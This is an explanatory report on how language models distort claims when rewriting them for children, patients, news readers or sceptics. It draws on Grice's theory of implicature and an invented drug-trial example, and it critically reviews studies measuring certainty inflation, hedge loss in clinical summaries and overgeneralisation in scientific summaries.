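# Meaning drift when AI rewrites content for readers with different backgrounds

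## What has to survive when a claim is rewritten

People use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to rewrite texts for particular readers. They might put a hospital letter into plain English, adapt a textbook chapter for eleven-year-olds, or reword a headline so that a sceptical relative keeps reading. In this report, the original text is the source and the result is a rewrite, which may be a paraphrase, a simplification, a summary, a translation or a reframing (the same claim with different wording, values or emphasis to fit a reader's outlook). Meaning drift occurs when a rewrite changes the claim itself, the people it covers, its firmness or its evaluation, and nobody tells the reader. A rewrite is faithful when the source supports it and factual when evidence about the world supports it, so a rewrite that overstates its source can still be true.

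Patients often encounter such rewrites. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 20% use chatbots to help understand lab results and 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. Some of those people may only be asking general questions. KFF, a health policy organisation, polled the US public in early 2026 about a use closer to rewriting and found that 13% had uploaded medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to an AI tool for an explanation or advice.

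In schools the source is usually an article or a chapter. In the Chartered College of Teaching's *From novelty to normal* (2026), teachers increasingly report using AI to adapt texts for different reading ages. A New Jersey literacy coach writes in EdSurge that someone first suggested Diffit, an AI tool for levelling texts, when eighth-grade teachers feared their students could not read *All Quiet on the Western Front*. The sceptic, by contrast, may not have asked for a rewrite. Somebody else rewords the headline in the hope that a person who distrusts its publisher will take it in.

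The model receives the source and the instruction as one stretch of text and produces the new version one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes how probable every possible next piece is, given everything so far, and the software picks one. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), an experiment on rewritten scientific and medical findings, Belem, Wu and colleagues let the software draw at random from the likeliest pieces that together held 90% of the probability, a common practice. The same request can therefore produce different rewrites. Nothing compares the finished rewrite with the source unless the model or the surrounding software adds a checking step. Instructions also tend to be short. For *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), Google researchers gave each model a school grade, a list of terms to keep and the text, with a standing instruction to respect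 the original's style and meaning, and left the model to determine what counted as the meaning.

### The parts of a claim

An invented example helps here. Neither the drug nor the trial exists.

> In a randomised trial of 1,000 adults aged 60 to 75, strokes occurred in 20 of 500 people on the drug and 30 of 500 on placebo (risk ratio 0.67, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.16). The drug may lower the risk of stroke in this age group.

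The risk ratio is 4% divided by 6%, so people on the drug had strokes about two-thirds as often. The interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. It runs from a 62% reduction to a 16% increase, which includes no effect (a ratio of 1).

The proposition is that the drug lowers the risk of stroke, which is a causal claim. Its scope is adults aged 60 to 75. The hedge "may" and the interval set the expressed certainty, which is how firmly the text states the claim, whether or not it is true. The claim also includes quantities and an attribution to one randomised trial. The source gives no advice, though a 68-year-old reader with high blood pressure will probably look for some. The last part is the evaluation conveyed by word choice, which is neutral with "lower" but would not be with "slash".

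These parts of a claim can change independently, even in opposite directions. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) compared findings in papers with news stories and tweets about them, scoring causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism separately. In one pair, the paper linked fathers' conversations about weight to dieting and unhealthy weight control in adolescents. The report changed fathers to parents and adolescents to kids, and it turned the correlation into a causal link that "could" exist. The causal claim became stronger while its certainty fell. If the report were graded on a single scale of "exaggeration", one change would offset the other.

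A rewrite has to preserve different kinds of uncertainty. Wührl and colleagues point out that a writer can be unsure of a number ("approximately 50%"), of how widely a finding applies ("mainly observed for") or of whether it holds at all ("possibly associated with"). Belem and colleagues add that verbs such as "suggest" and attributions such as "according to" also mark claims as tentative. In their radiology example, the source offers chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation among others for extra space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase simply attributes the space to the disease. The paraphrase keeps every anatomical detail, yet a doctor who relied on it could start treating the wrong illness.

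### What a sentence entails and what it suggests

A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is true. The trial report entails that some people on the drug had strokes, but not that the drug works. Readers also infer things the text does not entail, and the standard account of these inferences comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice.

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observes that people in conversation generally cooperate. They expect one another to give as much information as the purpose requires, to have evidence for it, to be relevant and to be clear. A hearer uses those expectations, together with the words, to work out what the speaker must have in mind. Grice calls what a speaker conveys in this way, without saying it, an implicature. For example, a motorist has run out of petrol, and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by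 implies that the garage is open, since the remark would otherwise be pointless, but the sentence is still true if the garage is shut.

The trial could be rewritten in one line as "Fewer people on the drug had strokes," which the source entails. But a patient who has just asked whether the drug works will reason like the motorist and conclude that it does. A check that only tests whether each sentence follows from the source would pass this rewrite.

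Readers also draw conclusions from vagueness. In another of Grice's examples, someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The listener would normally infer that the speaker does not know the town. Simplified texts are vague on purpose, so a reader of "some people had strokes" cannot tell whether the researchers lacked the count or the model dropped it.

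A careful paraphrase often keeps a claim's implicatures along with its content, because most of them depend on what the speaker says and not on the exact words. Grice makes an exception for implicatures that arise from the manner of saying it. A reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" has described singing, but has also insulted the singer. Other implicatures come from the conventional meaning of a single word. The University of Washington's *Grice*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example "She is poor, but she is honest." Replacing "but" with "and" keeps the facts and removes the slur on the poor. Paraphrasing can lose both kinds of implicature because it changes the manner of expression and small connecting words.

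A writer can easily repair a misleading conversational implicature by adding a clause that cancels it. Six more words are enough in "Fewer people on the drug had strokes, though chance could explain the difference."

### Four rewrites of the invented trial

| Reader | Rewrite (invented) | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| A child | "Doctors tested a medicine to see if it helps older people avoid strokes, which hurt the brain. Fewer people who took it had a stroke, but the doctors don't know yet if the medicine was the reason." | Quantities go; the age range becomes "older people"; certainty stays |
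| A patient | "In a study, 4 in 100 people taking this drug had a stroke, compared with 6 in 100 taking a dummy pill. Ask your doctor about starting it." | Scope widens; the hedge and the interval go; advice appears |
| A news reader | "New drug cuts strokes by a third, study finds" | Certainty rises; scope goes; only the relative quantity remains |
| A reader distrustful of drug companies | "The drug's makers say it may prevent strokes, but their own trial failed to prove it" | Attribution and evaluation change; quantities and scope go; the hedge stays |

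The headline is the easiest to fault. Its arithmetic is correct, since 4 is a third less than 6, but it omits that the reduction amounts to two people in every hundred and that the trial could not rule out no effect at all. The problem with the patient's version is harder to spot because it gives both percentages accurately. Without the interval, though, they suggest a settled difference, and the advice is based on that.

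The version for the distrustful reader conveys the level of certainty more accurately than the headline does. It keeps "may", and a trial with this interval did fail to prove a benefit. But the source has no information about who ran the trial, so "the drug's makers" and "their own" are additions, and they give the reader a reason to suspect a motive.

### Acceptable loss and drift

A rewrite has to be judged for a particular reader. It fails if that reader would accept something the source does not support, or miss something that would change a decision. Omission alone is not a failure, since every shorter text omits something. The child's version leaves out every number in the trial but still passes, because a nine-year-old has no decision to make that depends on them. The same text would fail for a 68-year-old choosing whether to take the drug, who has to weigh two strokes in a hundred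 against side effects and cost.

This makes the test hard to apply in advance. Grice compares information to money, in that the giver often does not know what the recipient will want it for. For example, the rewriter may not know whether the child has a grandmother who takes the drug.

One option is to tell the reader what has changed. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2025) describes a system that rewrites a textbook passage for a pupil's grade, then replaces selected parts with versions that match the pupil's interests, such as explaining Newton's third law through basketball or art. The system highlights the replaced parts, so a pupil can see that the basketball is not part of the physics. This works for a self-contained example, but a change of grade level affects the whole text, so highlighting would mark everything and tell the pupil very little.

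People also disagree about whether a rewrite has changed a claim's meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a study that had models polish academic claims, annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed on which claims had changed. When Wührl and colleagues asked people with degrees in the relevant fields to label causality and generality, agreement was about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Belem and colleagues found agreement of about 0.25, on a similar scale, when people judged which of two texts was more certain. A drift rate based on one or two judges therefore depends partly on who the judges are. Some of the disagreement arises because the tasks are difficult, but people may also have different ideas of what makes two texts equivalent in meaning.

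### Three standards of sameness

One view is that a rewrite is right if it conveys what the author meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* traces the theory behind this view to a 1957 paper in which Grice began to separate what a speaker means from what a sentence means. The view works well for irony, since a literal paraphrase of "X is a fine friend", said of a man who has just betrayed a secret, reverses the meaning. It works badly for hedges. Suppose a paper says that a drug "may" lower a risk, but its lead author privately believes that it does and wrote "may" only to satisfy a reviewer. "The drug lowers the risk" would then match the author's belief, and arguably the author's meaning, but go beyond the evidence in the paper. A model also can't know what the author privately believes, and co-authors may believe different things.

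On one account, two texts mean the same if they have the same truth conditions, that is, if they are true in exactly the same situations. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, turns this into a practical test by looking for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. For example, changing "roughly 1.5 percent" water in a mineral to "exactly 1.5 percent" rules out a true value of 1.49 percent, and changing "the effect may persist" to "the effect will persist" rules out the effect vanishing. The test is useful because nobody needs to know which situation is the actual one.

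Kaliutau's test checks entailment in one direction only. Let S be the set of situations in which the source is true and R the set in which the rewrite is true. The test looks for a member of S outside R. If there is none, then S ⊆ R, so the source entails the rewrite. Full equivalence also requires R ⊆ S, and a shorter text almost never meets that condition, because leaving out a detail makes the text true in more situations. For a simplification, it is sensible to require that the source entail the rewrite and that a separate account cover what was left out.

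In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning*, the Google researchers had models rewrite 15 Wikipedia articles and 5 from MIT News for four school grades, then estimated the share of source sentences whose meaning was preserved. The share ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 depending on the model, which is high for texts that go down to fourth grade. But the measure counts all sentences equally, so a rewrite that loses one sentence in twenty would still score 0.95, even though the lost sentence could be the one with the age limits. The measure also doesn't penalize additions.

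Kaliutau also tried a stricter checklist that covers qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and cause, and rejects any rewrite that adds or drops a proposition. It suits an editor who only wants the grammar fixed, but it would reject the child's version of the stroke trial, and it doesn't cover evaluation or advice. Truth conditions are generally little help in checking those two, since a piece of advice such as "Ask your doctor about starting it" is neither true nor false.

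Under the third standard, a rewrite succeeds if the reader ends up believing what someone who fully understood the source would believe. This covers implication and tone, as well as framing effects, where equivalent wordings lead people to different choices. It also allows for sources that are unclear to the reader. "Risk ratio 0.67" may convey nothing to a patient, in which case a freer version does better than a close one. The LearnLM Team applied a version of this standard in a randomised trial. Students aged 15 to 18 studied the same textbook chapter in either the team's system or an ordinary digital reader, and the team compared how well they learned.

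What readers believe after reading a rewrite depends on them as well as on the text. Someone who discounts every claim from a drug company might arrive at the right degree of belief only if the rewrite overstates the evidence. If we judged the rewrite only by that belief, it would succeed, but few people would call it faithful. Testing readers is also slow and must be repeated for each new kind of reader.

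Some of these standards are easier to apply than others. Anyone with both texts can check whether the rewrite makes a statement that the source does not entail, and this check catches the headline and the invented "makers". It does not catch the patient's version, because the percentages all follow from the source and the advice is neither true nor false. Learning how that version affects patients' beliefs requires asking them.

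## How tentative claims become firm ones

If a model drops "may" from the finding of the invented stroke trial, it becomes "The drug lowers the risk of stroke in this age group." A reader who has only the rewrite probably won't notice the change, because the drug, illness and people are all still correct.

"May" is a hedge, a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain. *Intuition-Talk*, an article on why philosophers so often write "intuitively", traces the term to the linguist George Lakoff and distinguishes two kinds of hedge. Approximators make the content of a claim less precise, as in "the drug sort of helps". Shields keep the content the same but weaken the writer's commitment to it, as in "it seems that the drug helps".

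Verbs, adjectives, adverbs and nouns can all make a claim tentative. In *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles*, Kilicoglu and Bergler (2008) started from a list of 63 hedging words and added synonyms. They noticed that a verb is much more likely to be a hedge when a "that" clause follows it. "Suggest" is a hedge in "the results suggest that the drug works" but not in "the doctor suggested a walk", so counting hedging words gives only a rough measure of certainty.

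The changes below come from rewrites that Belem and colleagues collected after asking models to paraphrase a scientific finding or report it as news.

| What carried the uncertainty | Source | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | Happiness at having a child "may be strongest" the first time | It "is strongest" the first time |
| Weak verb | Peer influence "appears to" matter in antibiotic decisions | Colleagues' opinions "heavily" influence them |
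| Report of a perception | Participants "perceived" advertisements to break a rule | Participants "identified" advertisements as breaking it |
| Statement of fit | A theory is "consistent with" genetic studies | Genetic studies "confirmed" it |
| Correlation | How far a pore repels water is "correlated with" its activation | Repelling water "directly dictates" how the pore opens and closes |

The change from "perceived" to "identified" is easy to miss, but it turns the participants' judgment into a statement that the advertisements broke the rules. People can perceive a breach that never happened, whereas "identified" implies that the breach occurred.

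The verb "discover" also makes a tentative claim firm. In one source, studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate, while in Claude Haiku 4.5's rewrite, "Scientists have discovered" this. Attributing a claim to someone else usually weakens it, but "discovered" still commits the writer to the claim.

Models also weaken claims. In one of the same team's examples, a model changed the statement that a policy "is therefore shown to be more effective" to say that "the results suggest" it is more effective.

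### Certainty distortion

To find out how often such changes happen, Belem and colleagues start from an imaginary function c that gives the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1. For one source and its rewrite, the change is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

so a positive δ means that the rewrite is firmer. Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of rewrites in which anything changed:

CD = (number of rewrites with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (number of rewrites)

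CD is the sum of an upward part, CD↑ (the share of findings with δ > 0), and a downward part, CD↓ (the share with δ < 0). A model that overstates 30 findings in a hundred and understates another 30 has a CD of 60%, although its rewrites may be as firm as their sources on average.

The team uses an LLM judge, a language model that compares texts in place of a human rater, rather than calculating c. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compares the two texts without being told which is the source and chooses one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If the two answers point in opposite directions, the team records no change.

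The sources were 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital. The team picked half of the X-ray sentences for sounding uncertain and half for sounding certain. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote each scientific finding as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified each X-ray sentence for a patient.

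| Certainty distortion (%) | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Every model turned tentative claims into firm ones most often when rewriting for news. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used phrasing from science journalism, such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept "We find" and the source's verbs.

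These rates count every shift the judge flagged, even slight ones. When the team counted only the cases where the judge answered "clearly", the distortion rate in news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model. An earlier version of the judge also reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing tasks and models than for estimating harm, and a rate of 75% does not mean that three-quarters of the rewrites would mislead someone.

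The direction of the changes is more worrying, since random errors would tend to cancel out. On the scientific findings, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were roughly even, with ratios of 0.9 and 1.0. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, the highest ratio of the five, and Llama 3.3 was the only model that lowered certainty more often than it raised it (a ratio of 0.6). GPT-5.4 nano's results on scientific findings are therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a medical report.

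Some imbalance could arise simply because a text that already hedges heavily has little room to become less certain. To check this, the team ranked the sources by certainty and compared the most tentative quarter with the firmest quarter. On science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the tentative findings, while the models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the firm ones. The two groups are the same size, so limited room can't explain the difference. Llama 3.3 was again an exception, lowering firm texts at least as often as it raised tentative ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that were already firm. For example, where researchers wrote that they "show" a meal had a lasting effect, Gemini wrote that the analysis "proves" it.

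Shortening explains part of the rise in certainty. A model can save words by cutting "the evidence suggests that", and shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty. But several models also raised certainty in 45% to 55% of the news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length. In those cases they often replaced a weak verb with a strong one, which saves no space.

The reason the X-ray sentences fared better than the scientific findings is less clear. Belem and colleagues suggest that models fall back on familiar, firmer phrasings for general scientific claims because their training data contains many such claims, but it contains nothing about an individual patient's chest. The prompt for scientific paraphrases also told models to avoid copying phrases from the source, while the X-ray prompt did not. A model that has to avoid "these results suggest" must find one of the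 few other phrases of exactly the same strength. Also, half of the X-ray sentences, such as "The right lung is clear", had no hedge to lose.

### Larger models and longer texts

The five models above are mostly small and cheap, so the team also tested larger ones from three of the families on news rewriting and X-ray paraphrase. In the next table, the downward rate is the total minus the upward rate.

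| Model | News: total (%) | Up | Down | X-ray paraphrase: total (%) | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 | 25.8 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5 | 15.1 | 24.4 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 19.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 29.1 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 27.0 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
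| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 27.4 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 | 24.3 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 | 18.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger models distort less in some cases. In the Claude family, news distortion falls from 74.8% to 55.7% with size, almost entirely because the larger models overstate less. In the GPT family, the total barely changes, but the errors shift toward understatement, and GPT-5.4 understates news findings about twice as often as it overstates them. Understatement is still distortion, since a reader may dismiss a well-supported result, but it isn't the error described in the paper's title, *From 'May' to 'Is'*. On X-ray paraphrase, GPT-5.4 overstates again. A general rule that models inflate certainty therefore has several exceptions among the stronger models. The team ran these tests between March and May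 2026, so they do not cover models released later that year.

People more often paste in a whole document than a sentence. Belem and colleagues had the five original models rewrite 500 abstracts from 2020, early enough that people almost certainly wrote them, and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. Here the judge matched each claim in the source with its counterpart in the rewrite, then compared their certainty. Depending on the model, certainty changed in 15.0% to 24.8% of the matched claims in abstracts and 2.0% to 5.0% of the matched sentences in X-ray reports.

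The rates are lower than for single sentences, but they apply to each claim, and an abstract makes several. If each of five claims has an independent 20% chance of changing, about two-thirds of rewritten abstracts will contain at least one change. Inflation was also more dominant in the abstracts, with between 3.1 and 11.3 increases for every decrease, compared with between 0.9 and 4.6 in the X-ray reports. The team treats these results as provisional because it has not compared the matching procedure with human judgments.

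Comparing a claim with its source is harder when an AI research agent merges several papers into one statement, because no single source sentence corresponds to it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) therefore compares the evidence that supports a claim with the evidence that qualifies it. A yes-or-no check for support would miss a claim that has lost only some of its qualifications.

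### Are human writers any better?

Each of the 397 scientific findings came with a sentence from a real news story about it. Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on those human-written sentences and found certainty distortion in 23.9% of them. The best of the original five models distorted certainty about twice as often on the news task.

The team doesn't present this as a fair comparison. A journalist may have read the whole paper or worked to an editor's brief, whereas the models were given one sentence. The selection probably also favored the journalists, because the team kept only findings whose news version human raters had scored at least 4 out of 5 for carrying the same information. That would have removed many of the less faithful news sentences, while the models' rewrites weren't filtered this way. A fair comparison would give people and models the same sentences and instructions.

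Published papers offer some indirect evidence about how AI help affects hedging. *SciZoom* (2026) is a collection of research papers from before and after language models came into wide use. In its abstracts on machine learning and language processing, the frequency of ten hedging words, such as "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. Models could have caused this fall by removing hedges from authors' drafts, but it is only a correlation, and authors may have become bolder for other reasons, such as competition for places at conferences.

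### Hedges in clinical documents

A hedge in a patient's notes can determine what care they get next. "Possible pneumonia" may call for another scan, while "pneumonia" may call for antibiotics. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested whether models keep this distinction in 1,200 clinical documents, with 200 from each of six types, including discharge diagnoses, radiology findings and pathology reports.

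A rule-based program extracted 9,184 pairs from these documents, each made up of a cue ("possible") and the medical term it applies to ("pneumonia"). Every pair has one of five levels:

- certainly absent, as in "no evidence of" (3,233 pairs)
- probable, as in "likely" (2,147)
- possible, as in "cannot exclude" (2,631)
- indeterminate, as in "unclear" (467)
- not asserted, as in "rule out", where the writer only names something to check for (706)

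Three models from 2025 (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then wrote a handover summary of each document for another clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. The researchers searched the output for each medical term and, where they found it, recorded whether its level of certainty had changed. The ranges below cover the three models under the basic instructions.

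| | Summary for a clinician | Version for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Terms found again in the output | 50–55% | 33–48% |
| Of those, same level of certainty | 43–46% | 34–39% |
| Of those, cue gone and term stated as definite | 38–42% | 43–45% |

Smaller shifts were rare. Models moved 4% to 6% of the retained terms only part of the way towards certainty and hedged 1% to 2% of them more heavily than the source did. On these figures, when models change a hedge, they usually delete it.

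The models do not seem to misunderstand the hedges. When Du and colleagues gave 500 of the pairs to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked for the level of each, it was right 78% of the time. It did best on plain absence and worst on "possible", which it had to tell apart from "probable".

But the headline figures depend on some questionable choices. Negations make up 35% of the pairs. "No evidence of pneumonia" expresses no doubt, so a test of whether models preserve doubt should probably exclude such phrases or report them separately. The paper gives no breakdown by level for the rewriting tasks. The negations may also produce false alarms. The paper's list of negative cues includes "no", "denies" and "absent" but not "not", and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers assigned a level to the output. If they used the same list, "You do not have pneumonia" would count as a lost cue and a definite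 diagnosis, even though it is a good plain-English rewrite.

The search for terms has a similar problem, because it accepts only the exact term, a variant form or another phrase that a large medical dictionary links to the same concept. A patient version that turns "pleural effusion" into "some fluid around your lung" could easily fail the search and count as an omission. The patient versions had the lowest retention rates, and some of that gap may be due to the models following the prompt. Because of the search's limits, the certainty figures for patient versions also cover only the terms that stayed recognisable, which may not be typical of the rest.

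The levels overlap. "Suspicious for" appears under "probable" in the paper's main table but under "possible" in its full list of cues, which also puts the word "possible" under both "possible" and "not asserted". Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the pairs and judged 82% correct on average. Given the other evidence, it is believable that models often turn hedged diagnoses into definite ones, but the "roughly two in five" figure could be far from the true rate.

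Ansari (2026), in *The Slop Paradox*, used a simpler measure that doesn't depend on finding medical terms. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 450 chest X-ray reports in three ways, and software counted phrases such as "possible", "cannot exclude" and "may represent" before and after. The loss for a report is

loss = 1 − (hedges in rewrite ÷ hedges in source)

with a minimum of zero. Only 94 of the reports contained any of these phrases. Among them, summaries for the patient's medical record lost 43.7% of the hedges on average, rewrites in a standard clinical format lost 32.3%, and examples written for a training dataset lost 26.4%.

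The last two kinds of rewrite were on average 4.6 and 3.7 times as long as their sources, so the model dropped hedges even when it had plenty of room. But at least half of the reports in those longer versions kept as many hedges as before, so the losses were confined to a minority. Ansari points to reports on healthy patients, where a model may reduce everything to "Normal chest X-ray" and lose a careful phrase such as "no definite pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). Counting hedge words also introduces errors, because replacing "possibly" with "perhaps" registers as a loss, and an extra "may be" about one finding can offset a deleted "possible" about another.

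### Do patients get a worse version?

Belem and colleagues found that four of five models distorted certainty less often when simplifying an X-ray sentence for a patient than when paraphrasing it. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The same was true of those four models when the team replaced its judge with an older classifier. But Du and colleagues found that all three of their models preserved certainty less well in versions for patients than in summaries for clinicians.

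Both results could be true, because one team compared simplification with paraphrase and the other compared it with summarisation. Patient versions could be worse than summaries and better than paraphrases. But the instructions probably account for some of the difference. The simplification prompt used by Belem and colleagues required models to preserve all clinical information, add no interpretations and omit nothing medically important, while their paraphrase prompt required only a one-sentence paraphrase. The better score for simplification may therefore reflect the stricter instructions and have little to do with the intended reader. The patient prompt in the other study also required models to keep the clinical meaning, but it included a calm and supportive tone, which may be harder to achieve while leaving a diagnosis open.

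The size of the gap between the two studies is harder to explain. Both tested Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first, it raised the certainty of 2.8% of the matched sentences in whole X-ray reports. In the second, it stated 45% of the terms that survived into patient versions as definite. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the first includes sentences without a hedge, which are most of the sentences in an X-ray report. But findings sections from the same collection average about six sentences, and every report in the test had at least one that sounded uncertain. Even if each report had only one such sentence, and every increase fell on it, the rate for uncertain sentences would be about 17%, still well below 45%.

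A gap that large probably comes mostly from the measures and the documents, and much less from the model. The judge compares how certain two passages sound, so "You do not have pneumonia" would pass, while a method that looks for listed terms and cues may fail it. Discharge summaries are also longer and messier than X-ray findings, and Du and colleagues favoured documents with many levels of uncertainty, which give a model more chances to make errors. Running the pairwise judge on their patient versions would show how much of the 45% remains.

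Experts may also disagree about whether a rewrite has changed how certain a claim is. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) scores certainty separately from factual accuracy. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well on accuracy, but the radiologists who evaluated the summaries agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.53 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

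## How findings about some people become claims about everyone

A rewrite can keep every hedge and still overstate a finding by widening its scope, meaning the people, conditions, doses, places and times it applies to. If a model shortens the last sentence of the invented stroke trial to "The drug may lower the risk of stroke," it keeps "may" but drops the age group. The claim now covers 40-year-olds, although the trial enrolled nobody under 60.

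Small changes of grammar can also widen a claim's scope. "People who take the drug have fewer strokes" turns the trial's counts into a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantifier such as "some" or "4%". *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much the coverage of generics varies, with examples ranging from "Squares have four sides", which has no exceptions, through "Birds fly", true of most birds, to "Pit bulls attack children", true of only a few pit bulls. A reader can't tell from the grammar where the stroke sentence falls in this range. The sentence is also hard to check against the source, because nobody can say exactly which situations a generic rules out.

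Changing the tense has a similar effect, as when "was effective in this trial" becomes "is effective". "In the trial, fewer people on the drug had strokes" is true whatever caused the difference. Rewritten as "Fewer people on the drug have strokes", it becomes a general claim that is false if the difference was due to chance, which the trial could not rule out.

A model can also turn a description into advice, such as "Adults over 60 should consider the drug." A single trial can't support that advice, which also depends on side effects, cost and the other treatments available. The researchers may have avoided making a recommendation because they thought their evidence was too weak.

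### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models make these changes. They collected 200 abstracts, half from four medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *BMJ*, and half from four multidisciplinary journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. They also used 100 full articles on clinical studies. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts, and some of them also wrote 600 summaries of the articles. The prompts simply asked for a summary, told the model to work step by step, or told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

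Two experts in text analysis and science communication then read the claims about results in every source and summary. They coded a text as "generalised" if at least one claim was a generic, was in the present tense or recommended an action, and otherwise as "restricted". A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, independently coded 100 of them. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is much higher than the roughly 0.2 that Wührl and colleagues found when people judged how general a claim was, probably because tense is easier to spot.

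The main measure is a net rate:

overgeneralisation = (generalised summaries − generalised sources) ÷ number of sources

The table gives the results for the 100 medical abstracts with the simple prompt. Twenty of the abstracts were already generalised. The oldest model in each family comes first.

| Model | Generalised summaries (of 100) | Overgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 14% |
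| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 30% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 45% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 21% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | 31% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 69% |
| Claude 2 | 19 | −1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 26% |

The paper's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. That range combines results from different prompts. The 73% is for LLaMA 3.3 when told to avoid inaccuracies, an instruction that made most models overgeneralise more.

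In another respect the rates are too low, because 20 of the 100 abstracts were already generalised and could not be widened on this measure. Of the other 80, LLaMA 3.3 widened 71, ChatGPT-4o 48, DeepSeek 29 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14. Narrowing was rare, and none of the six newer models narrowed more than five abstracts with the simple prompt.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The table supports this for LLaMA and for the GPT models up to ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 reversed the trend. Claude's rate also rose with each version, though no version differed significantly from the abstracts. The test included no earlier version of DeepSeek, but with the simple prompt DeepSeek did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2.

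### A measure of tense

The paper breaks the changes down by type for the four older models. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of the 200 abstracts introduced a generic in 51 cases, changed past tense to present in 41, and added advice in five. With the simple prompt, all four models removed advice slightly more often than they added it.

The same breakdown shows that the overall measure depends on tense. For every older model and every prompt, the number of abstracts that went from restricted to generalised equals the number that went from past to present tense. The counts match because of how the terms are defined. A generic is in the present tense, so a summary that adds one to a past-tense text also changes the tense. A source with a present-tense claim was already coded as generalised, so adding a generic did not change its code.

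Journals differ in the tense they use to report findings. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalised, compared with 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. When the older models summarised the multidisciplinary abstracts with the simple prompt, between 83 and 91 of the summaries were generalised, so there was almost no net change. The newer models summarised only medical texts, so LLaMA 3.3's 69% is not a rate for science in general. It partly measures medical findings moving into the tense that *Nature* and *Science* already use.

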